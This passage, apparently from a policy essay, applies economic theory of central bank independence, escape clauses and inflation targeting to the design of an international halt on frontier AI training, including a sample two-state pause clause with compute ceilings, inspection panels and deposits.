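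*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries. From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, where politicians had much more control (dates from Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Inflation also varied more under political control, but the paper found little evidence that central bank independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

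The lower inflation fits Rogoff's theory, but the theory also predicts that a conservative banker will let output fluctuate more. In the example, the variance of output is about 1.02 with the banker and 0.5 under discretion. Alesina and Summers found no clear sign of larger fluctuations in growth rates. Perhaps the shocks were small, or independent banks differed from the others in more than their dislike of inflation.

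In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) extended the comparison to 72 countries. They scored each bank's legal independence and counted how often its governor changed. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, and frequent changes of governor were a better indicator of high inflation. A halt authority with strong legal protection could likewise be weak in practice if governments kept replacing its head.

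Critics have questioned whether independence keeps inflation low. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that central banks stay independent where powerful groups, especially in finance, oppose inflation and defend the bank. Opposition to inflation could then explain both the independence and the low inflation. Campillo and Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade.

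If the critics are right, an authority cannot make up for a lack of public support for a halt, but it could still help a government that has broad support and comes under strong pressure at particular moments. Binder, who compiled a record of political pressure on central banks in 2018, found that on average ten percent of them were under such pressure, and that inflation was higher and more persistent where they were.

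### Taking the power back

Delegation still faces McCallum's objection, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, that it only moves the temptation to the government, which can take the power back.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress then constrained itself by giving the power to create money to a bank with private directors. But the charter of a successor, the First Bank of the United States, lapsed in 1811, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter. Opponents could end both banks by blocking renewal, without repealing anything, and a halt authority whose charter expires could be ended the same way.

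Defenders of delegation reply that taking power back is usually slow. Rogoff argues that an independent bank is useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, provided revoking it takes time, because surprise inflation affects output only for a while. In Congress, opponents can use hearings and debates to delay a change. *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (Giordani and Spagnolo, 2001) argues that political institutions can also reduce what a government gains by renegotiating, or prevent it from renegotiating. Giordani and Spagnolo consider the European Central Bank an example of credible delegation.

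These replies explain why delegation can last, but a government could use the same slow procedures to protect a simple rule. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, asks whether delegation still has an advantage over a rule protected in this way. In Perino's model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project and is tempted not to pay once the work is done. The government can write the promise into law, but this has a cost, and undoing the law has the same cost. The firm believes the promise only if paying would cost the government less than changing the law.

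If everyone knows beforehand what the project is worth, delegating the payment decision adds nothing, as McCallum said. If the value is uncertain, a fixed payment will sometimes be too high. Letting an official reduce the payment when the project turns out to be worth little makes the arrangement more valuable, so the government is willing to protect the arrangement with a law that is harder to undo.

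The inflation model supports the same conclusion. In an ordinary year, a government that has delegated to the banker with a weight of 0.4 could reduce its loss by 0.18 by overruling the banker, compared with 0.5 for breaking a simple rule of zero inflation. In a recession where s is −2, the gains are 1.06 and 4.5. The same political obstacle will therefore protect the banker in many situations where it would not protect the rule. These figures hold people's expectations fixed, but a public that foresaw the intervention would expect more inflation.

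Rogoff points out that if the whole legislature wanted to reverse the bank's decision, nobody would use the right to stall. An authority in charge of an AI pause would also lack this protection if all parties in a country came to believe that the country's rival was cheating.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

A dispute at the Federal Reserve has tested McCallum's objection. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies this and says that Trump wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

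A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged her removal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons, that a governor must have notice and a chance to respond, and that the protection from removal is constitutional. The justices required a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They also did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met it.

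On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal was unconstitutional. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports a 6–3 vote. The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will.

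Trump tried again in October, when he set up a committee to investigate Cook and wrote that she "shall" attend a White House hearing, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The committee consists of his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their posts. In early November both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

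Later that month Cook refused to appear. Her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to prepare, and that the new hearing date is December 14.

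At the start of December, Cook was still in office, more than 15 months after Trump tried to fire her. McCallum's objection is partly right, since Congress could repeal her protection and she kept her post by a single vote. But the president could not take the power back quickly, because Congress had granted the protection and judges were willing to enforce it. Perino cites two studies that found delegation improves commitment when several actors with different interests can each block a change. In an AI halt, a 15-month delay would give a rival time to prepare its response.

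The threat of removal may affect even a governor who keeps the job. The Supreme Court majority noted that governors would have that threat in mind when they voted if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removing them. Nobody outside the Fed can tell whether this has already happened.

### Appointing and protecting a halt authority

Two states that create an authority by treaty can require the consent of both to dismiss its head. They also have to agree on whom to appoint. If each state named half the members, those members would probably vote as their governments told them.

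In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Christina and David Romer propose a two-tier system for central banks in which politicians choose a board of trustees and the trustees appoint the policymakers. Two states agreeing to pause AI development could jointly choose trustees, each with a veto over names, and let the trustees appoint the authority's director. Vetoes can cause deadlock, so the agreement should specify who runs the authority while a post is empty.

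Long terms make officials care more about later years, and Rogoff thinks this strengthens their concern for their reputations. Overlapping terms limit what any one government can change. At the Fed, one governor's term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years normally fills two of the board's seven seats.

McCallum himself defends independence on similar grounds in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010). He observes that lower interest rates begin to raise output and employment within two or three months but take a year or two to raise inflation. An impatient policymaker will therefore allow too much inflation. A new AI model may likewise bring in revenue long before anyone discovers what harm it can do, so officials with short terms may be too ready to permit it.

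The Cook case suggests that a removal clause should list the grounds for removal, state whether conduct before the appointment counts, and let the official see the evidence and answer it. It should also name a panel that the accusing government does not control, and keep the official in office until the panel decides.

A halt authority would also need secure funding. Congress does not control the Fed's budget, but a halt authority that relied on yearly contributions could lose its inspectors whenever a member refused to pay. Losing staff would be a particular risk under the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a version of the proposal by Scher and colleagues, because a planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations counts as approved if the agency does not respond to the report of it within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but it needs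 enough staff to notice when a deadline is approaching.

It would be safer to treat silence as refusal and to have members pay for several years in advance. Some governments have set up budget votes similarly, so that a penalty returns if no one acts.

In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, Plosser (2016) argues that a central bank with a narrow task and few powers can keep its commitments more easily, and that the public can hold it to account. A broad mandate makes an institution's priorities more likely to shift, so a halt authority should not also have the job of promoting its members' AI industries.

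### Access to evidence

An authority that relies on developers' own test results cannot tell whether developers have slanted them in their own favor. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website lets the agency refuse a training run if the state does not give it enough access to the training data.

The agency would keep what it learns confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge for itself. This protects commercial and military secrets, but a rival would usually see only the agency's decisions. The rival has more reason to trust those decisions if its own nationals are among the inspectors, as they would be under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

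States might prefer to make the decisions themselves and ask the authority only for advice. Ludema and Olofsgård, in *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (2008), find that if time inconsistency is not too severe, a government with a well-chosen adviser can do as well as one that delegates, and may do better if it is also unsure which policy is best. An advisory body might therefore be enough for a mild slowdown. It is less suitable for a full halt between rivals, who would be strongly tempted to ignore its advice.

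### Votes on exemptions and amendments

The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It makes it easier to stop a training run than to permit a forbidden one. The agency can pause a run on its own, but it needs a two-thirds vote of an Executive Council to exempt an activity from the limits. The reasoning is the same as for an inflation cap, because states are mainly tempted to develop too much AI, just as monetary policymakers are mainly tempted to allow too much inflation.

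How much the vote protects a member depends on the size of the council. Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China and perhaps add others later. With two members, a two-thirds vote requires both, so either could block an exemption. If a third country joined, any two members could outvote the third. A state that had agreed to the halt because it had a veto would then lose that veto, unless the text separately required its consent.

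Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet analyse a similar arrangement between political factions within one country. The faction in power can choose any policy within set limits, and can exceed them if the other faction agrees. Applied to a halt in AI development, this arrangement would let two states drop a limit that both consider pointless. But they could also agree to resume too early, which would also endanger countries without a vote.

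The treaty text lets the agency's technical secretariat change the compute thresholds by a separate procedure. If that procedure were easier than the two-thirds vote needed for an exemption, a state that wanted to exceed 10²⁴ operations would ask for a higher threshold instead. Raising a threshold should therefore need at least as large a majority as granting an exemption, but the secretariat could be allowed to lower one more easily.

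A US law could instead give a domestic regulator discretion to block or permit frontier training. The regulator could act on new evidence without waiting for a foreign government to agree. But after *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its head at will. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers further exceptions to the president's removal power, and AI regulation has no obvious precedent from that era.

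The president would therefore largely control how the regulator used its discretion. A rival would have no vote on exemptions and could infer little from the regulator's current caution about what a successor might do. A promise by a company alone is usually even weaker, since its board can amend it.

### How cautious the authority can be

Members will not tolerate unlimited caution. Rogoff expects a legislature to complain that its conservative central banker keeps interest rates too high, and then to reappoint the banker because people will expect less inflation the following year. This arrangement works only if the banker is not too conservative. In the inflation model with V equal to 4, discretion gives a loss of 4. A banker whose weight on output is below about 0.18 produces a larger loss, so the government would gain on average by taking the power back permanently.

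In a halt, members may be tempted to cheat long before they want to leave. In the earlier game between two states, a joint halt was worth 3 to each and a joint race 1. Suppose the authority is so cautious that it forbids some harmless and useful models, which lowers the value of the halt to 3 − d. Both states still prefer the halt to a race as long as d is less than 2. But a state that breaks the halt while its rival obeys still gets 4, so it now gains 1 + d. If the rival responds by racing for one period, the state loses only 2 − d. The promise therefore holds if

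δ ≥ (1 + d)/(2 − d)

For reputation to sustain the halt, δ must be at least 0.5 when d is zero, as before, 0.67 when d is 0.2, and 1 when d is 0.5. If d is above 0.5, reputation cannot sustain the halt even between states that care as much about the next period as about the present one, although both would still rather halt than race.

The authority can be more cautious if inspectors are likely to catch a breach early, before the cheater gains much. Otherwise, it needs to be less cautious. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website lists medical technology and self-driving vehicles among the activities the council could exempt. Exempting such activities, where the models are safe, would give members less to gain by breaking the halt.

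## Leaving room for judgement: escape clauses and constrained discretion

Exempting safe models in advance helps only with circumstances the drafters foresaw. In an emergency they did not foresee, a government may have to choose between following a rule that has become dangerous and breaking its commitment. Economists have studied two ways to avoid this choice. An escape clause lets the government suspend the rule, while *constrained discretion* combines a fixed public goal with limited freedom to decide how and how fast to reach it.

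### Suspending a rule when shocks are large

In 1989 the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard examined a mixed strategy in which a central bank follows a simple rule in normal times and sets it aside when a shock is unusually large. The reasoning is that a rule keeps expected inflation low mainly through what the government does in ordinary years, because most years are ordinary, but does most of its harm in a few very bad ones.

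The inflation model gives a measure of the possible gain from this. Let λ and k equal 1 as before, and suppose that 90 percent of years bring no shock, 5 percent bring a deep recession (s = −4), and 5 percent bring an equally large boom (s = 4). The variance of shocks is then 1.6. Under the escape clause, the government keeps inflation at zero in years without a shock and chooses it freely in the others.

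| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 2.8 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2.6 |
| Simple rule with an escape clause | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Ideal contingent rule | 0 | 1.8 |

The clause achieves nearly everything that the ideal contingent rule would. It looks better with these numbers than it otherwise might, because every shock is either zero or enormous and the two are impossible to confuse. If shocks came in all sizes, the government would have to treat two years with similar shocks quite differently, and the clause would help less.

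The example also assumes that something stops the government from using the clause in ordinary years. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann built a deterrent into her model. The government appoints a conservative central banker and can overrule the banker, but it incurs a fixed penalty if it does.

An extreme banker cares only about inflation and would always hold it at zero. If overruling this banker adds 0.7 to the government's loss, the government leaves the banker alone in an ordinary year, when it would gain only 0.55 from setting inflation itself. In the deep recession it would gain 12.8. The banker knows this and raises inflation to 1.93, just far enough that the government no longer benefits from overruling, though it would have liked 2.53. The expected loss is 1.92, compared with 2.11 for the best conservative banker whom nobody can overrule. The government never uses its power,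 because the threat of being overruled makes the banker give way.

### A penalty that separates ordinary times from emergencies

The same reasoning applies to a halt. Suppose a state loses 10 by keeping the halt in an ordinary year and 100 in a rare emergency, and faces a fixed penalty if it leaves.

| Penalty for leaving | In an ordinary year | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Leaves | Leaves |
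| 30 | Stays | Leaves |
| 150 | Stays | Stays, at a cost of 100 |

With a penalty of 30, the state complies in normal years and leaves in an emergency. A penalty of 5 is too low to secure any halt for the rival, since the state would rather pay it than comply even when nothing is wrong. A penalty of 150 keeps the state in when it ought to leave, and may deter it from signing in the first place. If one year in twenty brings an emergency, the state's average cost is 14.5 a year with the penalty of 150 and 11 with the penalty of 30.

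Any penalty between 10 and 100 would work on these figures, but a state's decision to leave depends on how much it gains, not on why it gains. A government that saw a chance to win a decisive lead might also value leaving at 100, and it would accept the penalty of 30 as readily as a government in real danger. This hardly matters in the inflation model, because only a large shock makes leaving so attractive. In a halt, however, outsiders can mistake a large opportunity for a large emergency. The penalty therefore needs to be combined with conditions on when a state may leave and what it may do afterwards.

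### What the gold standard shows about exits

Governments on the gold standard promised to exchange paper money for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, interpret the system before 1914 as a contingent rule with one main exception. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold, print money and borrow heavily. People understood that it would return to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment.

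Returning to the old price mattered because of wartime lenders. If the government had returned to gold with a lower value for its currency, it would have repaid them in money worth less gold. Lenders who expected this would have demanded higher interest or refused to lend.

An exception like this preserves trust if it meets three conditions:

- Others can see that the event has happened. Nobody needed a government's word for it that Napoleon was at war with Britain.
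- The party that uses the exception did not bring the event about. Governments do start wars, but hardly for the sake of printing money.
- Others expect that party to come back to the rule, on the original terms.

Bordo and Kydland would include only the most important exception in a rule. Adding more could make the rule fit events more closely, but they argue that a long list makes the rule harder to understand and gives people more reason to doubt the government's will to obey it.

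Britain kept the price of gold at £3.85 an ounce from 1717 to 1931, with two interruptions. The first began on February 26, 1797, when the Bank of England stopped redeeming its notes for gold after a run on country banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. The war ended in 1815, but the Bank asked for postponements in 1816 and 1818 as each date for resuming redemption approached. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements as discretion because the emergency that justified the exception was over. Each postponement also gave people a reason to doubt that redemption would ever resume.

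Parliament finally set a timetable in 1819, and Britain returned to the old price of gold in 1821, although falling prices were hurting farmers and manufacturers. Keeping this promise may have made the next suspension, during the First World War, easier to finance. Bordo and Kydland suggest that it helped Britain pay for more of the war with debt and paper money. Britain went back to the old price in 1925, after a painful deflation, but left gold for good in 1931.

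In the United States the return came closer to failing. The government issued paper "greenbacks" during the Civil War without saying when it would redeem them in gold. Congress began to withdraw them in 1866, stopped in 1868, and in 1875 voted by a majority of one to set January 1, 1879 as the date for redemption. Investors nevertheless expected the return. The economist Charles Calomiris, whose figures Bordo and Kydland reproduce, estimated how far investors expected the greenback to rise by comparing the yields on bonds payable in gold and bonds payable in greenbacks. In most half-years between 1869 and 1878 their expectations were close to what happened. One of the two large errors came in early 1876, when the coming election put the return in doubt.

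A well-designed exception can strengthen a rule. During the banking panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Bank of England was free to issue more notes than its gold reserves normally allowed, and it withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards. Because panics had been one of the main threats to the gold standard, the Bank's ability to deal with them gave people more reason to trust its promise to exchange notes for gold.

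This record comes mostly from the strongest economies of the time. An earlier version of *The gold standard as a rule* (Bordo and Kydland 1990) points out that other countries often treated the fixed price of gold more as a desirable goal than as a rule. The AI case is also harder because returning to the old rule undoes less. A government that returned to the old price of gold undid much of what it had done during the suspension, but a state that trains a powerful model while a halt is suspended still has the model when the halt resumes. The drafters therefore have to decide what happens to it.

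### When the exit brings on the emergency

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, raised a serious objection to escape clauses that a government can use by accepting a fixed penalty. In his example, members of the European Monetary System fixed their exchange rates but could devalue if they accepted the political embarrassment. If workers expect a devaluation, which would make imports more expensive, they may demand higher wages to compensate. If the government then holds the exchange rate, firms cannot afford those wages and unemployment rises, so the expectation of a devaluation makes it more damaging to avoid one.

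The inflation model has the same problem. If a government can leave a rule of zero inflation, it gains half of (e + 1)² by doing so in an ordinary year, where e is the inflation people expect. Suppose it also suffers a loss of 1.5 whenever it leaves. If people expect it to leave only in large shocks, e is 0.05 and the gain in an ordinary year is 0.55, so it stays. If people expect it to leave every year, e is 1 and the gain is 2, so it leaves. Either expectation proves correct with the same government, shocks and penalty, but society's expected loss is 1.85 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

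A larger penalty would help here. With a penalty of 3, the government would stay in ordinary years even if people expected the worst, and would still leave in both large shocks, when it gains at least 4.3 by leaving.

Obstfeld worked through four examples in which shocks come in many sizes and the government can only devalue. The table uses his measure of loss, the proportional increase in the size of the shocks at which a government with perfect commitment would do equally badly. In each example he set the penalty at the level that would produce the best outcome if people expected that outcome.

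| Temptation | Share of expected depreciation the government goes along with | Loss with a permanently fixed rate | Loss with an exit, best outcome | Other possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | None |
| 0.0075 | 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 0.015 | 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2.40 and 3.29 |

The exit is better than a permanently fixed rate whatever people expect if the temptation is weak, but it may be much worse if the temptation is strong. In the third example, the chance of a devaluation in any period is 13.5 percent if things go well and 44.6 percent if they go badly. In the last example, the worst outcome is nearly as bad as making no promise, which gives a loss of 3.36. Obstfeld concluded that a government might do better to fix its exchange rate irrevocably if the risk of the bad outcome is substantial. He also doubted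 that anyone knows enough about an economy to set the penalty correctly.

A rival's expectations could do the same damage in a halt. Suppose again that staying in the halt means a loss of 10 for a state in an ordinary year, provided its rival trusts it to stay. If the rival expects it to leave, the rival will stockpile chips and plan its first training run, which makes staying riskier and raises the loss to, say, 40. With a penalty of 30 for leaving, the state would then leave in an ordinary year, just as the rival expected. A penalty of 60 would keep it in the halt in both cases and still let it leave in an emergency, when the loss from staying reached 100. If mistrust alone could push the loss in an ordinary year above 100, no fixed penalty would keep the state in the halt in ordinary years and still let it leave in emergencies, and allowing exit for a penalty would be a mistake.

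### A clause that lapses when an outsider comes close

The escape clause that AI developers have discussed most concerns competitors. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that a company will add protections if its models reach a stated dangerous ability, and delay development if the protections are not ready. Karnofsky worried that responsible companies would keep such promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested letting a company "cease adhering to these commitments" if somebody who is not keeping them is "close to building more capable models than ours". He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the terms.

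He credits more detailed wording to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company could continue development only if it thought the risks from other developers' work were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and its development was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

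The duty to confess works like Lohmann's fixed cost, since no company would want to announce that its product might cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky returned to the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that commitments need not be ironclad as long as falling short would embarrass the company. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company improve its security. But when the company is deciding whether to give up its place at the frontier, the penalty from embarrassment alone could easily be closer to 5 than to 30.

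Karnofsky meant the clause for early, voluntary promises, and hoped that wide agreement and strong enforcement would follow. In a binding halt, the clause would have trouble meeting any of the three conditions for preserving trust.

The most obvious difficulty is telling whether an outsider is close to the frontier, because laboratories keep their best models secret and "close" has no agreed meaning. Suppose that in any quarter there is a 5 percent chance that an outsider is close, and that intelligence services raise the alarm in 90 percent of those quarters and, by mistake, in 20 percent of the others. If the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one alarm within a year is 66 percent, and only about 19 percent of alarms are genuine. A halt that lapsed at the first alarm would probably end within a year, usually because of a false alarm.

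Better observation makes alarms rarer and more reliable. If inspections cut mistaken alarms from 20 to 2 percent, the chance of an alarm within a year falls to 23 percent, and about 70 percent of alarms are genuine. These figures are invented and assume that everyone reads the evidence honestly. A government that wants to resume development will tend to believe alarming reports, and if the evidence is secret, nobody can correct its judgement.

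The halt also helps to cause the event that ends it, because outsiders who keep working get closer to the frontier while its members stand still. At the threefold annual improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, an outsider whose training runs are effectively one-ninth the size would catch up in about two years without buying more chips. A clause that depends on an outsider's distance from the frontier would therefore turn many halts into pauses of a year or two.

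Clauses of this kind can also trigger each other. Suppose two developers each promise to stay paused unless the other comes close to overtaking it. If one mistakenly believes this has happened and resumes work, the other then has a real reason to resume too. Some of the commitments in Anthropic's 2026 policy also depend on what competitors do.

Karnofsky's and METR's versions also don't specify when a company would return to its commitments. Without a return date, a suspension can drag on, as Britain's did after 1815 and as the European Union's suspension of its budget rules did from 2020 through 2023.

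Omitting an escape clause for outside competition would not solve the problem, because the other members know that a state would break the halt anyway if it saw an outsider build a dangerous lead. A better clause would depend on an event that inspectors can confirm, such as a training run above a stated size, rather than on how close anyone is to a moving frontier. It would also limit what the state could do while the halt was suspended and, like a cap on inflation, would not change in response to private evidence alone.

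### Fixed goals and free instruments

An escape clause deals only with emergencies, but much of the judgement in running a halt concerns everyday matters, such as which inspections to carry out or how to treat a new training method. Inflation targeting offers a way to leave such decisions open without making the commitment meaningless.

In *Inflation Targeting*, Bernanke and Mishkin (1997) argued that this approach, which several industrial countries had recently adopted, was a broad framework rather than an ironclad rule, and they called it constrained discretion. Bernanke (2003) reduced it to two principles in *"Constrained Discretion" and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor. The central bank must establish a strong commitment to low and stable inflation through its words and especially its actions. As long as it keeps that commitment, it should do what it can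 to steady output and employment.

Under constrained discretion, the central bank has a fixed, public goal but is free to choose its instrument, usually the short-term interest rate. It publishes its forecasts and the reasons for its decisions so that outsiders can judge whether it is using that freedom to pursue the goal.

Bernanke argued that a firm goal gives a central bank more freedom to respond to shocks. In 2001 the Fed cut its interest rate by 4.75 percentage points in just under a year to fight a recession, and expected inflation hardly moved. People trusted the Fed to keep inflation low and did not take the cuts as a sign that it had given up on that goal.

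His other evidence came from oil prices. When they jumped in 1973 and 1974, US inflation excluding food and energy rose by about 7 percentage points. When they tripled between the end of 1998 and late 2000, the same measure stayed between 1.5 and 2 percent. Bernanke attributed the difference to inflation expectations, which the Fed had allowed to drift in the 1970s and had since brought under control. He acknowledged that the economy had also become more energy-efficient, but he did not think this could explain so large a change.

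*Inflation Targeting* (Mishkin and Posen, 1997) identifies New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom as the first three countries to adopt inflation targets. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made stable prices the central bank's main task. The finance minister and the bank's governor had to agree on a target and publish it, and the governor then set policy without instructions. The government could dismiss a governor for inadequate performance. It could also replace the goal, but only by a public order lasting at most 12 months. This resembles Lohmann's right to overrule, because having to act publicly discourages the government from using the power.

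The early agreements also listed events that could excuse a missed target, such as a natural disaster, a change in sales tax or a large swing in import prices. Outsiders could observe these events, and the bank did not cause them. When inflation went above the 2 percent upper limit in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, so dismissal was evidently less automatic than it had looked. In 1996 a new agreement raised the limit to 3 percent.

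The Bank of England has a gentler procedure. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to target. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor must write again. The governor wrote the first such letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. The procedure does not require the Bank to change interest rates in any particular way.

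### The test of 2021 to 2023

Inflation targeting faced its hardest test after the Covid-19 pandemic. Consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the United States in the year to June 2022, and by 11.1 percent in the United Kingdom in the year to October. Both central banks were aiming for about 2 percent. New Zealand's inflation reached 7.3 percent, when the top of its target range was 3 percent.

Judgement was part of the problem, because many central bankers treated the rise in inflation as temporary, much as Taylor had recommended ignoring the 1990 oil shock. The Fed did not begin to raise its interest rate until March 2022. The Bank of England missed its inflation target despite having to explain misses in open letters.

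Inflation then fell faster than many economists had expected, reaching 3 percent in the United States by June 2023. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout that year, whereas it had peaked at 10.8 percent when the Fed brought down inflation under Volcker. Long-term inflation expectations had also stayed much closer to the target this time, as Bernanke's argument predicts. But energy prices fell and supply chains recovered during the same months, so it is hard to say how much credibility helped.

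In 2020, after a decade in which inflation had mostly been too low, the Fed said it would make up for such periods by aiming for inflation somewhat above 2 percent for a while. This addressed the problem of the previous decade, but within a year inflation was too high. In August 2025 the Fed dropped the strategy and kept its 2 percent goal. It also removed wording that had committed it to respond only to "shortfalls" of employment, which some people had read as a promise not to raise interest rates merely because employment was high.

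The drafters of a halt are likely to make the same kind of mistake, which is a reason to fix the goal but leave room to change the methods. However, the Fed revised its framework on its own, as it had done with its unemployment threshold, whereas a rival state would want a say in any changes to a halt.

A halt also lacks a good equivalent of the monthly inflation rate. If the goal were simply "no dangerous development", each state could claim to be meeting it, so the fixed goal has to be something inspectors can count. Central banks could take more than a year to correct their mistake over inflation, but a state that misjudged a training run might have no time to correct the mistake. States should therefore have discretion over how to enforce the limit and when to be stricter than it requires, but not over whether to exceed it.

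### A sample pause clause

The following clause applies these ideas to the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues, for a halt agreed by two states. Its time periods are illustrative. "The authority" is an independent body that the two states would appoint jointly.

1. Neither party will allow anyone under its jurisdiction to carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations, or to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations.
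2. Each party chooses how to enforce these ceilings at home. Every three months it publishes an account of what it has done, which the authority's inspectors may check on site.
3. The authority decides whether to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It may lower a ceiling for up to six months at a time if it finds that smaller runs have become dangerous. It publishes its reasons within 14 days. Only the two parties together may raise a ceiling.
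4. A party may suspend the ceilings if a panel confirms that the other party, or anyone outside the agreement, has exceeded them or is about to. The panel includes inspectors from both parties and from other countries, and decides within 21 days. A party may not rely on an event that it helped to bring about.
5. During a suspension, a party may carry out training runs no larger than those the panel has confirmed, and inspectors keep their access. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the panel finds that the threat remains.
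6. When a suspension ends, the original ceilings apply again. The party places every model it trained above them under joint seal, and nobody may use or develop those models further.
7. A party that suspends the ceilings without the panel's confirmation forfeits the deposit it paid on signing. The other party may then suspend them for as long as the first does.
8. The agreement lasts for five years and then continues for two years at a time, unless both parties vote to end it sooner.

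| Subject | What binds | What leaves judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | The ceilings, which neither party can raise alone | The authority may refuse smaller runs or lower a ceiling |
| Enforcement at home | Quarterly accounts and inspection | Each party's choice of laws and methods |
| Suspension | The 90-day limit and the size of permitted runs | Whether the panel finds the evidence sufficient |
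| Return | The original ceilings and the joint seal | None |
| Leaving without confirmation | Loss of the deposit | Whether a party thinks leaving is worth the loss |
| Duration | Automatic extension | A joint vote to end the halt sooner |

Under the clause, a state that can prove the emergency can suspend the ceilings without losing its deposit. A state that cannot prove it, perhaps because the evidence would expose its spies, can still leave by forfeiting its deposit. With the figures used earlier, the deposit should be worth about 60 to each party, because a deposit of 30 would stop deterring a state from leaving as soon as its rival began to prepare for a departure. A state that gives up 60 also shows its rival that it had strong reasons to leave, though not whether those reasons were fear or ambition.

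The joint seal corresponds to returning to the old price of gold. It makes a suspension less useful to a state that only wants a lead, while still letting a state that needs to match a dangerous rival use its new models until the threat has passed. The seal would be hard to enforce, because model weights are easy to copy and researchers remember what they learned. It also does nothing about a state that leaves under article 7 and never returns.

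The 21-day period is also a compromise. The panel would decide too late if it waited for a large data centre to begin a training run. But such a data centre takes months to build, and the words "about to" allow the panel to start work when one appears outside the inspectors' reach. The most important judgement left open by the clause is how much evidence the panel should then require. If it requires too little, states will use the exception routinely, but a frightened state will pay the deposit and leave if the panel requires too much.

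An outsider could also train a dangerous model without exceeding the ceilings, once methods have improved enough. Article 3 would let the authority tighten the limits on the two parties, but that wouldn't help against the outsider. The parties could then raise the ceilings together or try to bring the outsider into the agreement. An exit for this case would bring back the problem with Karnofsky's wording, because the panel would have to judge how capable a secret model was instead of how large a training run had been.

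## Making the halt credible to a rival state

Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, but a state can keep an AI training run secret. A state that has halted AI development therefore has to judge from incomplete evidence whether its rival has done the same, and it has to do so in time to respond.

### How a rival forms its beliefs

A government that intends to keep its promise may behave for years exactly like one waiting for a good moment to break it. Backus and Driffill studied this problem for inflation in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), and Barro studied a closely related version in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986).

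In Barro's model, one kind of policymaker can make a binding commitment to zero inflation and always keeps it. The other kind cannot, but may imitate the first to keep expected inflation low. The public sees only the inflation rate, and everyone knows when the policymaker will leave office. Suppose the term lasts ten years, the policymaker gives every year equal weight, and people start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the policymaker is bound. As long as inflation has been zero so far, Barro's equations give this pattern:

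| Year | Public's belief that the policymaker is bound | Chance that an unbound policymaker breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
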